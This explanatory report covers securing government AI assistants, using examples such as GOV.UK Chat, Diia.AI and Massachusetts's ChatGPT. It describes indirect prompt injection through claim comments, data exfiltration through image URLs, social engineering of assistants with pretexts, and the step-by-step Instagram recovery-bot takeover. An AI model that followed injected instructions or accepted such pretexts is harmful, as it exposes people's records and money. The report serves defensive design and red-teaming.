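# Securing Government AI Assistants: Prompt Injection, Internal APIs and Stolen Credentials

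## What a government AI assistant connects to, and the four ways in

A government AI assistant answers questions or acts on requests that people make to a public body in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write replies by predicting one piece of text at a time. Some assistants only explain rules, such as those on parental leave or vehicle tax. Others can open a person's record, issue a certificate or redirect a payment, so they connect to systems that hold data on millions of people. Securing an assistant means making sure that nobody can use it, or its credentials, to reach records or take actions without permission.

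The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 64% of the 36 member countries surveyed used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, for at least one purpose in government. Germany and the United States did not take part, and the answers cover 2023 and 2024, so today's share is probably higher. Twenty countries used generative AI to support civil servants, while 13 used it in designing or delivering public services, mostly at the stage of ideas and prototypes. In New Zealand, the Government Digital Delivery Agency's 2026 *Cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* found 545 uses of AI across 59 organisations, double the previous count, with generative AI the most common type.

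Assistants that the public can talk to have spread more slowly. For the European Commission's *eGovernment Benchmark 2026*, van der Linden, Enzerink and colleagues (2026) sent test users to government portals in November 2025 and found an AI chatbot giving live support on 23% of them. Most of these chatbots could manage only basic exchanges, and 17.3% could hand the user over to a person. The low handover rate also matters for security, because staff are the usual fallback when software cannot establish who is asking.

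### One question, followed through the system

In this invented example, a benefits agency pays 2 million claimants and offers them an assistant that receives 1 million messages a month, an average of about 23 a minute. The assistant has four tools, meaning functions that software can run at the model's request. One searches public guidance, one reads a claim, one changes the bank details the agency uses to pay a claimant, and one sends a message. A claimant wants to know why this month's payment is lower than last month's.

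She types her question into the chat page, on the web or in an app. The page runs on her phone, so the agency cannot rely on any check that happens there. Someone with modest technical skill can alter the page, or bypass it and send messages straight to the agency's server.

Her question concerns her own claim, so she has to sign in. The sign-in service handles authentication, which means establishing who someone is. It requires a credential, which is anything that proves identity or permission to a system, such as a password, a key or an access token. If she passes, the service issues an access token, which a program presents to an API, an interface through which one program requests data or an action from another. The token is valid for set permissions and a set time. Authorisation is a separate step that decides what a person or program may do. A system that identifies her correctly can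 still give her somebody else's file if it gets authorisation wrong.

The agency's software then assembles the text that goes to the language model. The system prompt comes first and contains the operator's standing instructions on what the assistant is for and how it should answer. The earlier turns of the conversation and the new question follow. The model processes all this as one stretch of text.

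The model can respond with words or with a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text containing the name of a function and its inputs. It cannot open a database itself. Ordinary software, which the agency controls, either runs the function, usually through an API, or rejects the request.

A question about a lower payment will probably lead to two tool calls. One is a document search of the agency's guidance, which the agency has already split into passages. It has converted each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages close in meaning have similar numbers. The search converts her question in the same way and returns the nearest passages, which the software adds to the text the model reads. The other call fetches her claim through an internal API, one meant only for an organisation's own systems.

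The software can identify itself to that internal API with her access token, which opens only her claim, or with a service account, which belongs to a program and often has access to many people's records. A service account that can read any claim makes the assistant easier to build, but a failure earlier in the chain could then expose 2 million files. Her token better fits the principle of least privilege, which is to give each person or program only the access its task needs.

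The model now drafts a reply. A guardrail, a filter that inspects a model's inputs or outputs and can block or flag them, may check the draft before she sees it. The software also copies the exchange into the conversation store, where staff look for errors and abuse. This store is easy to forget when listing sensitive systems, but it holds whatever people type and whatever the tools fetch. Britain's technology department keeps its chatbot's questions and answers for 12 months, according to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*. Under the same rule, the benefits agency would hold 12 million claimants' messages, plus the replies.

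Outside suppliers are involved at nearly every step. One company may provide the model, another the servers and a third the sign-in service, and each holds some of the data or keys. The *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, lists suppliers, API keys and service accounts among the assets at risk. Poland has tried to reduce the number of suppliers. The assistant in its national citizen app runs on a Polish model that the state manages, so that no outside model provider sees the conversations, according to *Virtual assistant in mObywatel* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database.

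### Three kinds of assistant

Guidance assistants, such as GOV.UK Chat and the Polish assistant, answer from published material and do not open personal records. People used the Polish assistant 600,000 times in its first two months. Its makers restrict it to documentation the digital ministry controls, strip personal information from each message and do not link conversations to users. An attacker who took complete control of a guidance assistant would get little beyond wrong or embarrassing answers. But wrong answers from a government assistant can still cause someone to lose an entitlement, and where the operator removes less personal information than the Polish team does, stored conversations may contain plenty of private detail that users volunteered.

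Account assistants act for a signed-in person. Examples are the invented benefits assistant and Ukraine's Diia.AI, which can issue an income certificate within the chat, according to *Diia AI Assistant* (2025). A mistake by one of these assistants can disclose a record or move money. Other assistants can become account assistants over time. The Polish team plans to let its assistant fill in official forms, which will change its risks even if the chat page looks the same.

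Casework assistants help staff process what citizens submit. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) reported that the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI agents (assistants that carry out several steps with little supervision) to help collect patient information at its virtual contact centre, and that the US tax authority uses them to process customer requests. The supplier of the tax authority's agents said they will not pay out funds or make final decisions. Although only employees can open casework assistants, strangers write much of the material the assistants process, and the assistants may run with an employee's broad access to records.

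### Who attacks, and what they want

The best counts of attacks on public bodies predate most of these assistants. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reviewed incidents against European public administrations in 2024. Hacktivists, who attack for a political cause, accounted for nearly 63% of them, criminals for about 16% and state-linked intruders for 2.5% (Rowe, *Threat report on public administrations*). Six in ten incidents were floods of traffic meant to knock a website offline. Almost one in five concerned data, with employment services among the targets, and a tenth involved ransomware, which locks up files until the victim pays (ENISA, 2025).

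Those shares are a poor guide to harm. ENISA worked from open sources, where a ministry's website outage is easy to see but a spy copying files may never appear. In ENISA's wider review of threats to the EU, *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups* (2025), only 2% of hacktivist incidents disrupted a service, while state-linked groups carried out espionage against public administrations.

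A criminal attacking the benefits assistant would want the payments or the claims, whose names, addresses and incomes make later fraud more convincing. NCSC-IE describes a hypothetical attack on a tax office that combines both aims. A criminal takes over the software that coordinates the office's AI agents, bypasses the fraud checks, triggers refunds at scale and copies taxpayers' data. A hacktivist might only want to take the assistant down, or to get it to say something disgraceful and publish the screenshot. An intelligence service might want a single file containing an exile's address. ENISA's categories leave little room for people with private motives, such as a former partner who knows a claimant's date of birth or an employee who looks up a neighbour, though they may be among the most likely attackers of an account assistant.

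### The four routes

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it, and indirect when it arrives in a document, web page or message. It works because language models do not separate instructions from other data, according to a report by the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, summarised in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*. In the benefits assistant, an employer's comment on a claim could carry an indirect injection. When the claimant asks an innocent question, the software fetches her claim, and the attacker's words reach the model while she is signed in.

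An attacker can persuade the assistant that they are someone else without interfering with the model's instructions. They pose as a claimant, give a date of birth from an earlier leak, say they have lost their old phone and ask for payments to go to a new account. If the assistant is designed to accept the conversation as proof of identity, it will work as intended and the money will go to the wrong person. Fraudsters have long done this to call-centre staff, but they can try it on an assistant thousands of times, and no person is there to become suspicious.

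APIs that don't check permissions are a fault in the systems behind the assistant. An attacker signs in under their own name and asks for another person's claim by its number. If the internal API returns any claim the assistant requests, the attacker gets the file. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because an attacker can trick it into using its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. If the internal API is reachable from outside, the attacker can call it directly.

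An attacker with stolen credentials can bypass the chat. The credential might be an administrator's password, a key that a developer left in published code, or an access token copied from a supplier. NCSC-IE warns that AI systems often need elevated access and that credentials tend to multiply until they are hard to manage. Anyone with the service account's key can query claims directly, without passing through the chat's guardrails. Software vulnerabilities have overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way in and now start 31% of breaches, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). That category includes many flaws besides missing permission checks, but the figure is still a reason not to spend the whole security budget on the model.

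An agency finds out which routes are open by red-teaming, which means authorising people to try to break the system. Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal. A low rate can be misleading at a government's scale. Suppose that one in a thousand of the benefits assistant's million monthly messages is an attack and that 1% of attacks succeed. That makes 1,000 attempts and 10 successes every month. The rate also depends on the attacker. A filter that stops a stock list of known attacks may do much worse against an adaptive attack, which somebody designs or adjusts with knowledge of the defence it faces. The OECD found that only 14 of 36 countries require a risk assessment before deployment.

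### Which route threatens which tool

For the benefits assistant the four routes and four tools combine as follows.

| Tool | Hostile text | Persuasion about identity | APIs that fail to check permissions | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search public guidance | A planted passage distorts the answers | Nothing to gain, as the guidance is public | Drafts leak, if the search covers them | An attacker with publishing rights rewrites the guidance |
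| Read a claim | Hidden instructions enter through the claim's free-text fields | An impostor reads the victim's claim | One claimant reads another's claim | An attacker copies up to 2 million claims |
| Change bank details | A payment moves during the victim's own session | An impostor redirects the victim's payments | One claimant redirects another's payments | An attacker redirects payments in bulk |
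| Send a message | Claim details leave in a message to the attacker | An impostor receives the victim's messages | An attacker messages any claimant | Mass fraud goes out under the agency's name |

The worst damage an attacker can do depends on how the agency has built each tool. A message tool that can write only to the address on file is of little use for sending a claim to an attacker, and a stolen token that opens one record and expires in ten minutes does not expose 2 million. Persuasion generally affects one victim at a time, but an attacker with a key to the service account can reach all of them at once.

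Tools can also create risks in combination. It is reasonable for a benefits assistant to read claims and to send messages. If it can do both, though, an attacker can use hostile text to make it collect private data and send it out. Letting the assistant change bank details adds another risk, because an impostor who persuades it to read out a claim may learn the facts the agency asks for before it will redirect a payment.

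## Deciding what the assistant may see and do

An agency limits what a successful attack can gain by choosing which data the assistant may read and which actions it may take. Ten successful attacks a month on the benefits assistant would mean ten bad answers if it could only search public guidance, but perhaps ten stolen payments if it could also change bank details. Filters can reduce the number of successful attacks, but limits on the assistant's powers still hold when filters fail. Testers found GOV.UK Chat resilient, yet DSIT accepts that nobody can guarantee it will withstand every attempt. Britain, Ukraine and Massachusetts have set quite different limits on what their assistants may see and do.

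### GOV.UK Chat reads only published pages

The Government Digital Service (GDS), the part of DSIT that runs the GOV.UK website, gave its chatbot very little power. The chatbot links to the pages behind each answer, but it makes no decisions and takes no actions for the user. According to DSIT's privacy notice, it cannot access the services that other departments run, such as the site for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. It also cannot access anything people enter when they use such a service, for instance to apply for a passport.

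Even a public website needs filtering, because governments sometimes have a legal reason to publish personal data. GDS starts with more than 700,000 pages and uses the labels attached to each page to remove whole types of document that are likely to name people. It also drops some other material that does not suit a chatbot. About 100,000 pages remained in October 2025, which software had split into roughly 700,000 passages for searching. Removing entire document types is crude and probably loses some useful answers, but it is much easier to audit than a system that looks for names inside each page. Filtering by type still lets through any page of a permitted type that happens to mention someone.

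Whenever a department publishes or updates a page, the publishing system sends a copy to the search index. This keeps answers current, but it also lets anyone with publishing rights on GOV.UK change what the chatbot tells the public.

A separate filter compares each question with the fixed patterns of phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and similar data, and rejects the question before the system stores it if any of it matches. The filter can miss a diagnosis or a home address written into a sentence, because these have no fixed pattern. The consumer organisation Which? noted in *Government launches AI chatbot* that users can still enter their salary. DSIT expects a later check to stop personal data from appearing in an answer, but by then the system has already stored the question and passed it to the model.

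The model is Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, and GDS runs it inside its own account with Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic receives none of the questions or answers, but other companies still handle them, since Amazon runs the machines and GDS uses a Google service for analysis. Users sign in to the app, and a code tied to that sign-in groups their questions into a history. Which? reported that the government stores the conversations separately from people's sign-in identities. Clearing the history on a phone does not immediately delete the copy on the server.

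### What the pilot users asked for

More than 10,000 people asked GOV.UK Chat 26,000 questions in two public pilots. Some wanted an adviser who could see their personal information, which the chatbot does not offer, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). One commenter on the launch announcement gave a name, a passport number and a visa application number (the numbers are now blanked out) and asked officials to look into the case. People who share such details in a public comment box will do so in a chat window too, and passport numbers are not among the formats DSIT lists for its filter.

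GDS is working on handing such users over to a department's own support staff within the same interface. This is a conservative security choice because the staff already have access to the records and the chatbot never needs it.

The government also plans a more capable GOV.UK assistant. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that DSIT had selected it to help build and pilot one that would guide people through government processes as well as answer questions. It is meant to start with job seekers, offering career advice, helping them find training and directing them to services that fit their circumstances. It would remember earlier conversations, and users would control what it remembers and could opt out. Anthropic's engineers plan to work alongside civil servants so that the government can eventually maintain the system itself. These are plans as described by Anthropic, which has an interest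 in the project's success.

Memory would add a risk even if the assistant could never submit a form. A job seeker may well mention an illness, a dismissal or a criminal conviction. If the assistant keeps those details for later conversations, anyone who signs in as that person can ask for them. GOV.UK Chat tells people to leave out personal information, but GDS could not simply do the same here, because tailored advice depends on that information.

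GDS opened GOV.UK Chat to users of its app on 26 March 2026 without publicity, and more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions by the official launch on 14 May, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). GDS planned to start testing the chatbot on the website later in the year. The more capable assistant was further behind. In July 2026, GDS was still exploring how AI that acts for users could help them complete tasks, according to Cummings's *GOV.UK app* (2026).

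Cummings, who directs GOV.UK's products, also announced a test that would let people view their driver and vehicle records in the app. Her post describes no connection between those records and the chatbot. If GDS connected them, GOV.UK Chat would become an account assistant, and the security assessments GDS completed for a guidance assistant in September 2025 would no longer cover it.

### Diia.AI and its gateway

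Ukraine let its assistant, Diia.AI, issue official documents from the start. The assistant is part of Diia, the state's portal and app for documents and public services, which has more than 20 million users. It began issuing income certificates on the portal in September 2025. According to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), it has also worked in the mobile app since May 2026, where it issues residency certificates for adults and children and alerts people to traffic fines. It provides a link for paying a fine but does not make the payment, so a person still has to approve it.

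*Diia.AI*, an article by the Ukrainian industry alliance Digital State UA, gives the fullest account of the design. After the user signs in and gives consent, software strips names, addresses, document numbers and other identifiers from the request, so the model receives only something like "the user wants to open a business". The model, Google's Gemini running on Google's cloud, works out which service the user needs and requests it through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for describing to a model which services exist, what inputs each one needs and what it returns. Diia's systems fetch the data from state registries, generate the document and deliver it to the user's account and email. If a reply needs personal details, Diia adds them after the model has finished.

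The ministry calls the barrier between user and model a gateway, but has described inconsistently what happens there. According to the ministry's *A global case study from Google* (2026), the model works only with "anonymized information". Digital State UA describes complete removal of personal data. Oleksandr Bornyakov, the acting minister, told a conference in May 2026 that intermediary software "encrypts personal data" and decodes it when the reply comes back, as reported in dev.ua's *People just sat there and attacked us*.

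These are different techniques. Encryption makes text unreadable without the key, so a language model could do little with it. Bornyakov probably meant that software replaces each personal detail with a placeholder and later reverses the swap. In that case Diia must keep and protect a table that links placeholders to people. Simple removal needs no such table, because Diia already knows who has signed in. Anonymisation in the strict sense means that nobody can trace the data back to a person. That is true at most on Google's side of the gateway, since Diia has to know whose certificate it is issuing. An auditor would need to see which technique the system uses, and the public descriptions do not make that clear.

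The number of certificates is just as unclear. An early official count from Digital State UA was more than 1,000 documents and 35,000 users. A ministry official told RBC-Ukraine that there were over 6,000 certificates and 200,000 users by March 2026 (*Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*, 2026). Both counts work out at about three documents per hundred users. In May, according to dev.ua, Bornyakov reported more than 350,000 certificates from over 6 million requests, all before the assistant reached the mobile app. For the March and May figures both to be right, Diia.AI would have had to issue more than fifty times as many certificates in about ten weeks as in its first six months.

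A translation problem may explain part of the gap. The English version of the dev.ua article uses "references" where one would expect "certificates". The Ukrainian word is presumably *довідка*, which can mean an official certificate or a piece of information. If Bornyakov was counting answers as well as documents, the figures don't conflict. The smaller count is safer to use for certificates. Nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how many documents the assistant has issued. The ministry publishes neither an error rate nor a way to appeal against the assistant's mistakes, according to razomua.media's *Million in a Week* (2026).

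### What a gateway stops, and what it lets through

A gateway mainly protects against leaks to the model and its supplier. Google cannot store, lose or hand over a name it never received. The gateway also limits the damage if an attacker steers the model with hostile text, because the model cannot repeat personal details it was never given.

The protection depends on how well the software recognises personal details, and none of the official accounts gives its miss rate. Free text is hard to clean because people can identify themselves without giving a name, address or number, for example by writing that they are the only vet in a named village. Speech may be harder still. Diia's portal has accepted spoken requests since July 2026, according to the ministry's *Just say your request* (2026), and a voice can identify a person whatever they say. How much that matters depends on whether Diia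 converts speech to text before or after the gateway.

A model only has to pick the right service to issue an income certificate, but to explain to the benefits claimant why her payment fell, it needs the amounts, the dates and the reason for any deduction. The agency could remove her name and claim number before sending the rest. That would protect her from a casual reader at the supplier, but not from someone able to match the figures to other records.

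A gateway does not stop the assistant from carrying out a permitted action for the wrong person. Suppose a fraudster has signed in to Diia as somebody else and asks for an income certificate. The request contains no personal data for the gateway to remove, and the model correctly chooses the certificate service. Diia fills in the victim's income and delivers the document to the account the fraudster is using. Every component has worked as designed, and nobody can recall a copy once the fraudster has downloaded it.

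Before the assistant existed, dev.ua reported in *IT-worker, who has problems with fraudsters, continues to insist* that the founder of a Ukrainian software company said fraudsters had entered her Diia account through a bank identity they had created, then taken out online loans in her name. She considered this a hack of Diia. In *No one hacked Diia and no loans were issued through it*, dev.ua reported that the ministry denied any weakness in Diia was to blame. Whoever was right, a gateway between Diia and a language model would have made no difference, and it would not stop an attacker with a stolen service credential either.

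Ukraine's *Від ШІ-асистентів до ШІ-агентів* ("From AI assistants to AI agents", April 2026) sorts AI systems by how independently they act, from level 0 to level V. The ministry places Diia.AI at level III, where the system acts within set policies, a person monitors it, and confirmation is mandatory before any irreversible action. Yet the ministry advertises certificates that arrive after a single sentence in the chat, so it may not consider issuing one irreversible. The guidance's summary table lists prompt injection as a risk at level IV but not at level III, even though Bornyakov said many of Diia.AI's early users had tried to break it.

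### A staff assistant in Massachusetts

In February 2026 Massachusetts began rolling out OpenAI's ChatGPT to about 40,000 state employees rather than to the public. Staff can use it for quick research and to draft, outline and summarise documents. The dispute there is about where residents' information goes when an official pastes it into the chat.

Massachusetts bases its case for the assistant on keeping state data separate. According to the state's page, *Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant*, the workspace runs in a "walled-off environment", the data does not train public models, and officials have reviewed the supplier's security and privacy controls. Jason Snyder, the state's technology secretary, made a stronger claim in CBS News' *Massachusetts rolls out ChatGPT AI assistant for 40,000 government employees*: "all of our data will be within the commonwealth". Snyder also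 argues that AI is not going away, so the state should train its workforce to use it. Employees remain responsible for whatever they produce with the assistant.

Critics are uneasy that a private company handles the material. CommonWealth Beacon, a Massachusetts news site, reported that the three-year contract, worth roughly $4.3 million a year, had put state-held information within reach of a private AI system. In October 2026, after several hacking incidents involving AI, its reporter asked officials again how they were protecting residents' data. Officials maintained that the data was safe, but advocates still had concerns, and lawmakers were considering new bills on privacy and AI (Smith, 2026, *State says resident data is safe with state AI tool*).

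Sofi (2026) made a similar but more specific complaint about New York, which calls its staff assistant, run on Google's Gemini, a "secure environment". *State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance* objected that the public announcements link to no terms on whether the supplier keeps New York's data apart from other customers', where it stores the data, or what it may do with the text that employees type. Sofi was not writing about Massachusetts, but answers to the same questions would help settle the argument there. A promise not to train models on the data would settle only one of them. Snyder's remark about data staying within the commonwealth presumably refers to the state's own workspace, and outsiders would need the contract terms to know how long OpenAI keeps conversations and which of its staff can read them. The position is clearer for GOV.UK Chat, because the model's maker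 has no access.

The information staff handle can be sensitive. In another Massachusetts project, which began in December 2025, AI transcribes phone calls about food benefits and drafts a summary for the caller's record. The calls may include medical history or immigration status, according to The Shoestring (2026), a local news outlet. The state says it will store the summaries in its own systems under existing access rules.

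As the state describes it, the ChatGPT assistant drafts and summarises. An attacker who hides instructions in a document that an employee pastes in might make the assistant produce a misleading summary, and one who steals the employee's login might read past conversations. Connecting the assistant to case files or email would let either attacker do much more, even if the contract and the security review stayed the same.

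### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

Simon Willison, the British programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argued in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an assistant is dangerous when it can access private data, read text that an attacker could have written, and send information out. The attacker can then plant instructions in that text telling the assistant to send out the private data. A designer can prevent this kind of theft by removing any one of these three abilities, even if the attacker completely fools the model.

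Meta turned the idea into a design rule in *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Within one session, an AI agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should run only under supervision, with a person or some other reliable check approving what it does. Meta's third property is wider than Willison's because it covers changes as well as outgoing messages. Governments need the wider version because redirecting a payment does harm even if no data is leaked.

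The rule rests on reasoning about how the attack works, not on a measured drop in successful attacks. Soon after Meta published it, Willison pointed out that two properties can still be harmful, because an assistant that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage without seeing any private data. Meta then changed its label for that combination from "safe" to "lower risk".

The rule also covers only hostile text. It does not cover an impostor who signs in as the claimant and asks for her file, because that request contains no prompt injection. The rule also does little against missing permission checks or stolen keys.

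The rule allows an agent to start a new session with a different pair of properties, but an assistant that remembers earlier conversations, like the one planned for GOV.UK, could carry hostile text from one session into the next. Ukraine's guidance warns that human approval can become "rubber-stamping", in which people confirm an action without really checking it. An employee who approves several hundred requests a day is unlikely to notice a harmful one.

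A designer who counts only the "send a message" tool as an outgoing channel would miss others. If a chat page automatically loads images from any web address the model writes, an attacker can have the model put private data into an image's address, and the page will send that data to the attacker's server when it loads the image.

### The rule applied to the benefits assistant

The benefits assistant's four tools have the following properties, assuming that each claim can contain comments from employers or landlords.

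| Tool | Private data | Strangers' text | Changes something or sends data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search public guidance | No | Unlikely, if staff write all of it | No |
| Read a claim | Yes | Yes, in the comments | No |
| Change bank details | Yes | No | Yes |
| Send a message | Whatever the model puts in it | No | Yes |

No single tool has all three properties, but an assistant that can read claims and also send messages or change bank details has all three. An agency that approved the tools one at a time could easily miss this.

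The easiest fix is probably to keep text written by outsiders away from the assistant. The internal API could return only amounts, dates and standard reason codes, and leave the free-text comments for staff. The assistant could then tell the claimant that her payment fell because of, say, a deduction for an earlier overpayment. If the real reason appeared only in an employer's comment, the assistant would have to pass her question to a member of staff.

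The message tool needs narrower inputs. If the software sends only fixed templates, and only to the contact details already on file, the model cannot write a claim's contents into a message or choose who gets it. That works as long as no other tool lets the assistant change the contact details.

Changes to bank details are best kept out of the chat. The assistant can explain the process and link to an ordinary form, where the claimant types the new account number herself after a fresh identity check. If the agency does offer the change in the chat, ordinary software rather than the model should generate the confirmation screen and show the exact account number it is about to save, because an attacker who controls the model also controls any summary it writes.

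That leaves the assistant with search and a trimmed version of the claim, which is enough to answer the claimant's question. Most people who ask about general rules don't need the assistant to have their claim at all. If six in ten of the agency's million monthly messages were general questions, and the software fetched a claim only when a question required it, the model would handle 600,000 messages a month without receiving any personal record.

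The risk from the claimant's own messages depends on which claims the software can read. If it uses an access token that opens only her file, the worst she can do by typing hostile instructions is extract her own data. If it uses a service account that can read any claim, the agency has to treat every user's message as strangers' text. The on-screen reply then becomes a way to send data out, because it goes straight to the person typing. In that design the read tool has all three properties by itself, so removing the message tool would not help.

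## Checking who is asking: identity, account recovery and persuasion

The benefits assistant, limited to search and a trimmed version of the claim, is safe only if the claim belongs to the person typing. For most claimants, signing in is enough to establish this. Checking identity is harder when people have lost a phone, forgotten a password or never managed to open an online account, and ask the agency to let them in some other way. Fraudsters give the same reasons, so any alternative the agency builds will attract them too.

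### Helpdesk fraud without a helpdesk

Social engineering means deceiving a person into giving up information or access, instead of breaking the software. The impostor who has a leaked date of birth and claims to have lost their phone relies on a pretext, a believable story that explains why the usual check can't work. Fraudsters add urgency, perhaps by saying their rent is due tomorrow. They may also spread the request over several exchanges so that no single question sounds alarming. For instance, they ask what day the payments go out and later mention the date as if they had always known it.

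All of this also works on AI assistants. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security (2026) that AI bots are as eager to help as support staff and as easy to trick. An angry caller can't unnerve a language model, but its developers have trained it to be helpful, and it writes replies that fit the conversation so far. Once the conversation includes a sad story, the reply that fits is often to go along with it. If the assistant gives away a date in its second message, by the sixth it can mistake that date for something the claimant knew.

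Repeated attempts also let fraudsters refine the story, and unless the agency's software counts attempts against each claim, every conversation starts afresh.

An agency can make it impossible for an assistant to skip an identity check, whereas a call-centre employee who can change bank details can always make an exception to the rules. The software around the model keeps its own record of whether the person has signed in, and if they haven't, it rejects any request to read a claim, whatever they say to the assistant. Meta's recovery tool for Instagram shows what can happen when such a check is missing.

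### How attackers took over Instagram accounts

Meta began offering its AI support assistant widely on 19 March 2026. The company announced this in an update to *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), which listed password resets among the assistant's functions and promised responses in under five seconds. Meta had also started offering the assistant to some people in the United States and Canada who could not log in. According to Meta's dates, attackers were abusing account recovery on Instagram within about four weeks of the 19 March release.

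They later circulated a video of the method, which Krebs on Security and *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026) both described. The attacker used a VPN, a service that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to appear to be near the account owner's home, because Meta's systems treat a familiar location as a sign of the real owner. The attacker then asked for a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link the attacker's email address to the account. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the attacker copied it into the chat. A button for resetting the password appeared. After the attacker chose a new password, the owner could no longer log in.

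The code proved only that the attacker could read the mailbox they had just named, not who owned the account.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, gives a slightly different explanation. According to the letter, users of the tool, which Meta calls High Touch Support, could ask for a password reset link by email. The system should have rejected the request if the address they gave did not match the one on the account, but a bug in "a separate code path" caused it to send the link anyway. The same check was missing whether the attackers received a link or a code.

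The takeovers ran for 45 days, from 17 April to 31 May, according to the *Notice of security incident* (2026) that Meta sent to users. Meta discovered the problem only on the last day. By then attackers had put pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. Meta accepts that the Obama account was hacked but disputes that attackers used this method. The takeovers may have begun earlier, because Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, relayed a report that Telegram messages showed the method had been in use for several months. The end date is also uncertain, because users were still losing accounts a day after Meta announced a fix, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

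### Who the 20,225 were

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people as affected. In its letters to the states, Meta counted users if someone had reset their password through the tool, they had not turned on two-factor authentication, and an unauthorised person had probably logged in to their account. Meta called the result an upper bound because some of the people who logged in may have been the rightful owners.

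The count included account owners, probably because Meta built the tool for people who were locked out of their accounts, and some of them will have lost their old mailbox too. A reset link sent to an address Meta had never seen before could have gone to a thief or to an owner with a new email account, and the records of the two might look much the same.

*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports, from internal documents, that the incident affected about 34,000 accounts, that attackers breached 20,000 of these, and that they took over and changed the user names of more than 3,500. A changed user name is much better evidence of theft than a password reset, since short names sell for thousands of dollars. The true number of stolen accounts therefore probably lies between 3,500 and 20,225, if Meta has the dates right.

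Two-factor authentication probably accounts for part of the gap between 34,000 and 20,000, although Isaac and Tan do not explain it. It requires something besides a password to log in, such as a code from the owner's phone. The recovery tool let attackers replace the password but did not change the second factor, so they still could not log in. The attackers admitted that the method failed against such accounts, and Krebs on Security judged that even codes by text message, the weakest kind Instagram offers, would probably have stopped them. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Hijacked Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI Support Chatbot* reports that some victims believed the method worked despite two-factor authentication. Their claim conflicts with what Meta and the attackers reported, and they may have lost their accounts in some other way.

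A face check worked less well. When Instagram demanded extra proof of identity, attackers apparently made fake videos of the owners from photos on their accounts, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026). An agency that accepts selfie videos has to assume that attackers can find pictures of most claimants, and it needs a way to tell a live face from a generated one.

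### The bug or the chatbot

Meta blames the checks behind the assistant. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, acknowledged that some of these had failed but said "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself". The letter to Nebraska also says that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended".

This is plausible but incomplete. Ordinary software can easily compare two email addresses without a language model. If the comparison had worked, the request would have failed no matter what the attacker typed or the assistant replied.

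Critics think Meta's support assistant should never have had power over account recovery. Willison (2026) was amazed that Meta had connected a support bot to the whole recovery process, so that a single request could take over an account. Schneier, a security technologist, thought Meta had probably blocked this tactic, but that many others "cannot be blocked as a class" and that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for the job. The Next Web argued that a human agent would routinely have verified the caller.

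The comparison with human agents overrates the humans. The Next Web's own article mentions that thieves used to bribe telecoms insiders to move a victim's phone number to a new SIM card, so that they received the victim's codes. Schneier's argument is stronger, and it holds for any design in which the model judges whether a story is true. It does not hold for a reset tool that can send messages only to the address already on file, because no story can change where the message goes. A commenter on Schneier's post proposed this restriction and added that the assistant should not have direct access to the reset codes. A thief who already controls the owner's mailbox would still succeed.

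Meta's explanation also does not address the main design decision. An owner who has lost access to a mailbox needs some way to register a new one, but this is the riskiest request in account recovery. Meta's design apparently had only one check between that request and the account, and when that check failed, nothing else caught the error. Dan Moore of FusionAuth, which sells identity software, told CPO Magazine that authorisation was a harder problem for AI agents than authentication. Instagram failed at both, because it did not establish who was asking and had no rule to block the reset.

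Meta turned off the abused tool, cancelled the outstanding links and promised to repair the check before any relaunch, but otherwise changed little. According to documents that Isaac and Tan saw, it agreed to "leave all products on" and pause one experiment. Meta defended automated support by citing a 30% rise in recoveries of hacked accounts in the United States and Canada. It first published that figure in December 2025, three months before the assistant's wide launch, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the assistant works. There is still real demand for automated support. In 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, users who had lost accounts said they had no way to reach a human. A benefits agency with long phone queues would also be tempted to let software restore access in seconds.

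### Whether it was prompt injection

*How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta’s AI weakness*, a Reuters report published by Inside Retail, cites experts who described the tactic as prompt injection. Willison thought it hardly qualified as prompt injection.

Willison's term, prompt injection, is more useful for text that makes a model act against its operator's instructions. The Instagram attacker asked for something the tool existed to provide. That request fits the broadest reading of the term, since the model did what an attacker asked, but so does every dishonest request, including a false name typed into a form. The takeovers combined two of the four routes into an assistant: a false identity and a system behind the assistant that failed to check permissions.

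The label affects what an agency buys and tests. A guardrail that detects attempts to override the system prompt would probably not have flagged a short request to update an email address. A red team that tried only prompt injection might have judged the tool safe.

### Customer-service chatbots at DEF CON 34

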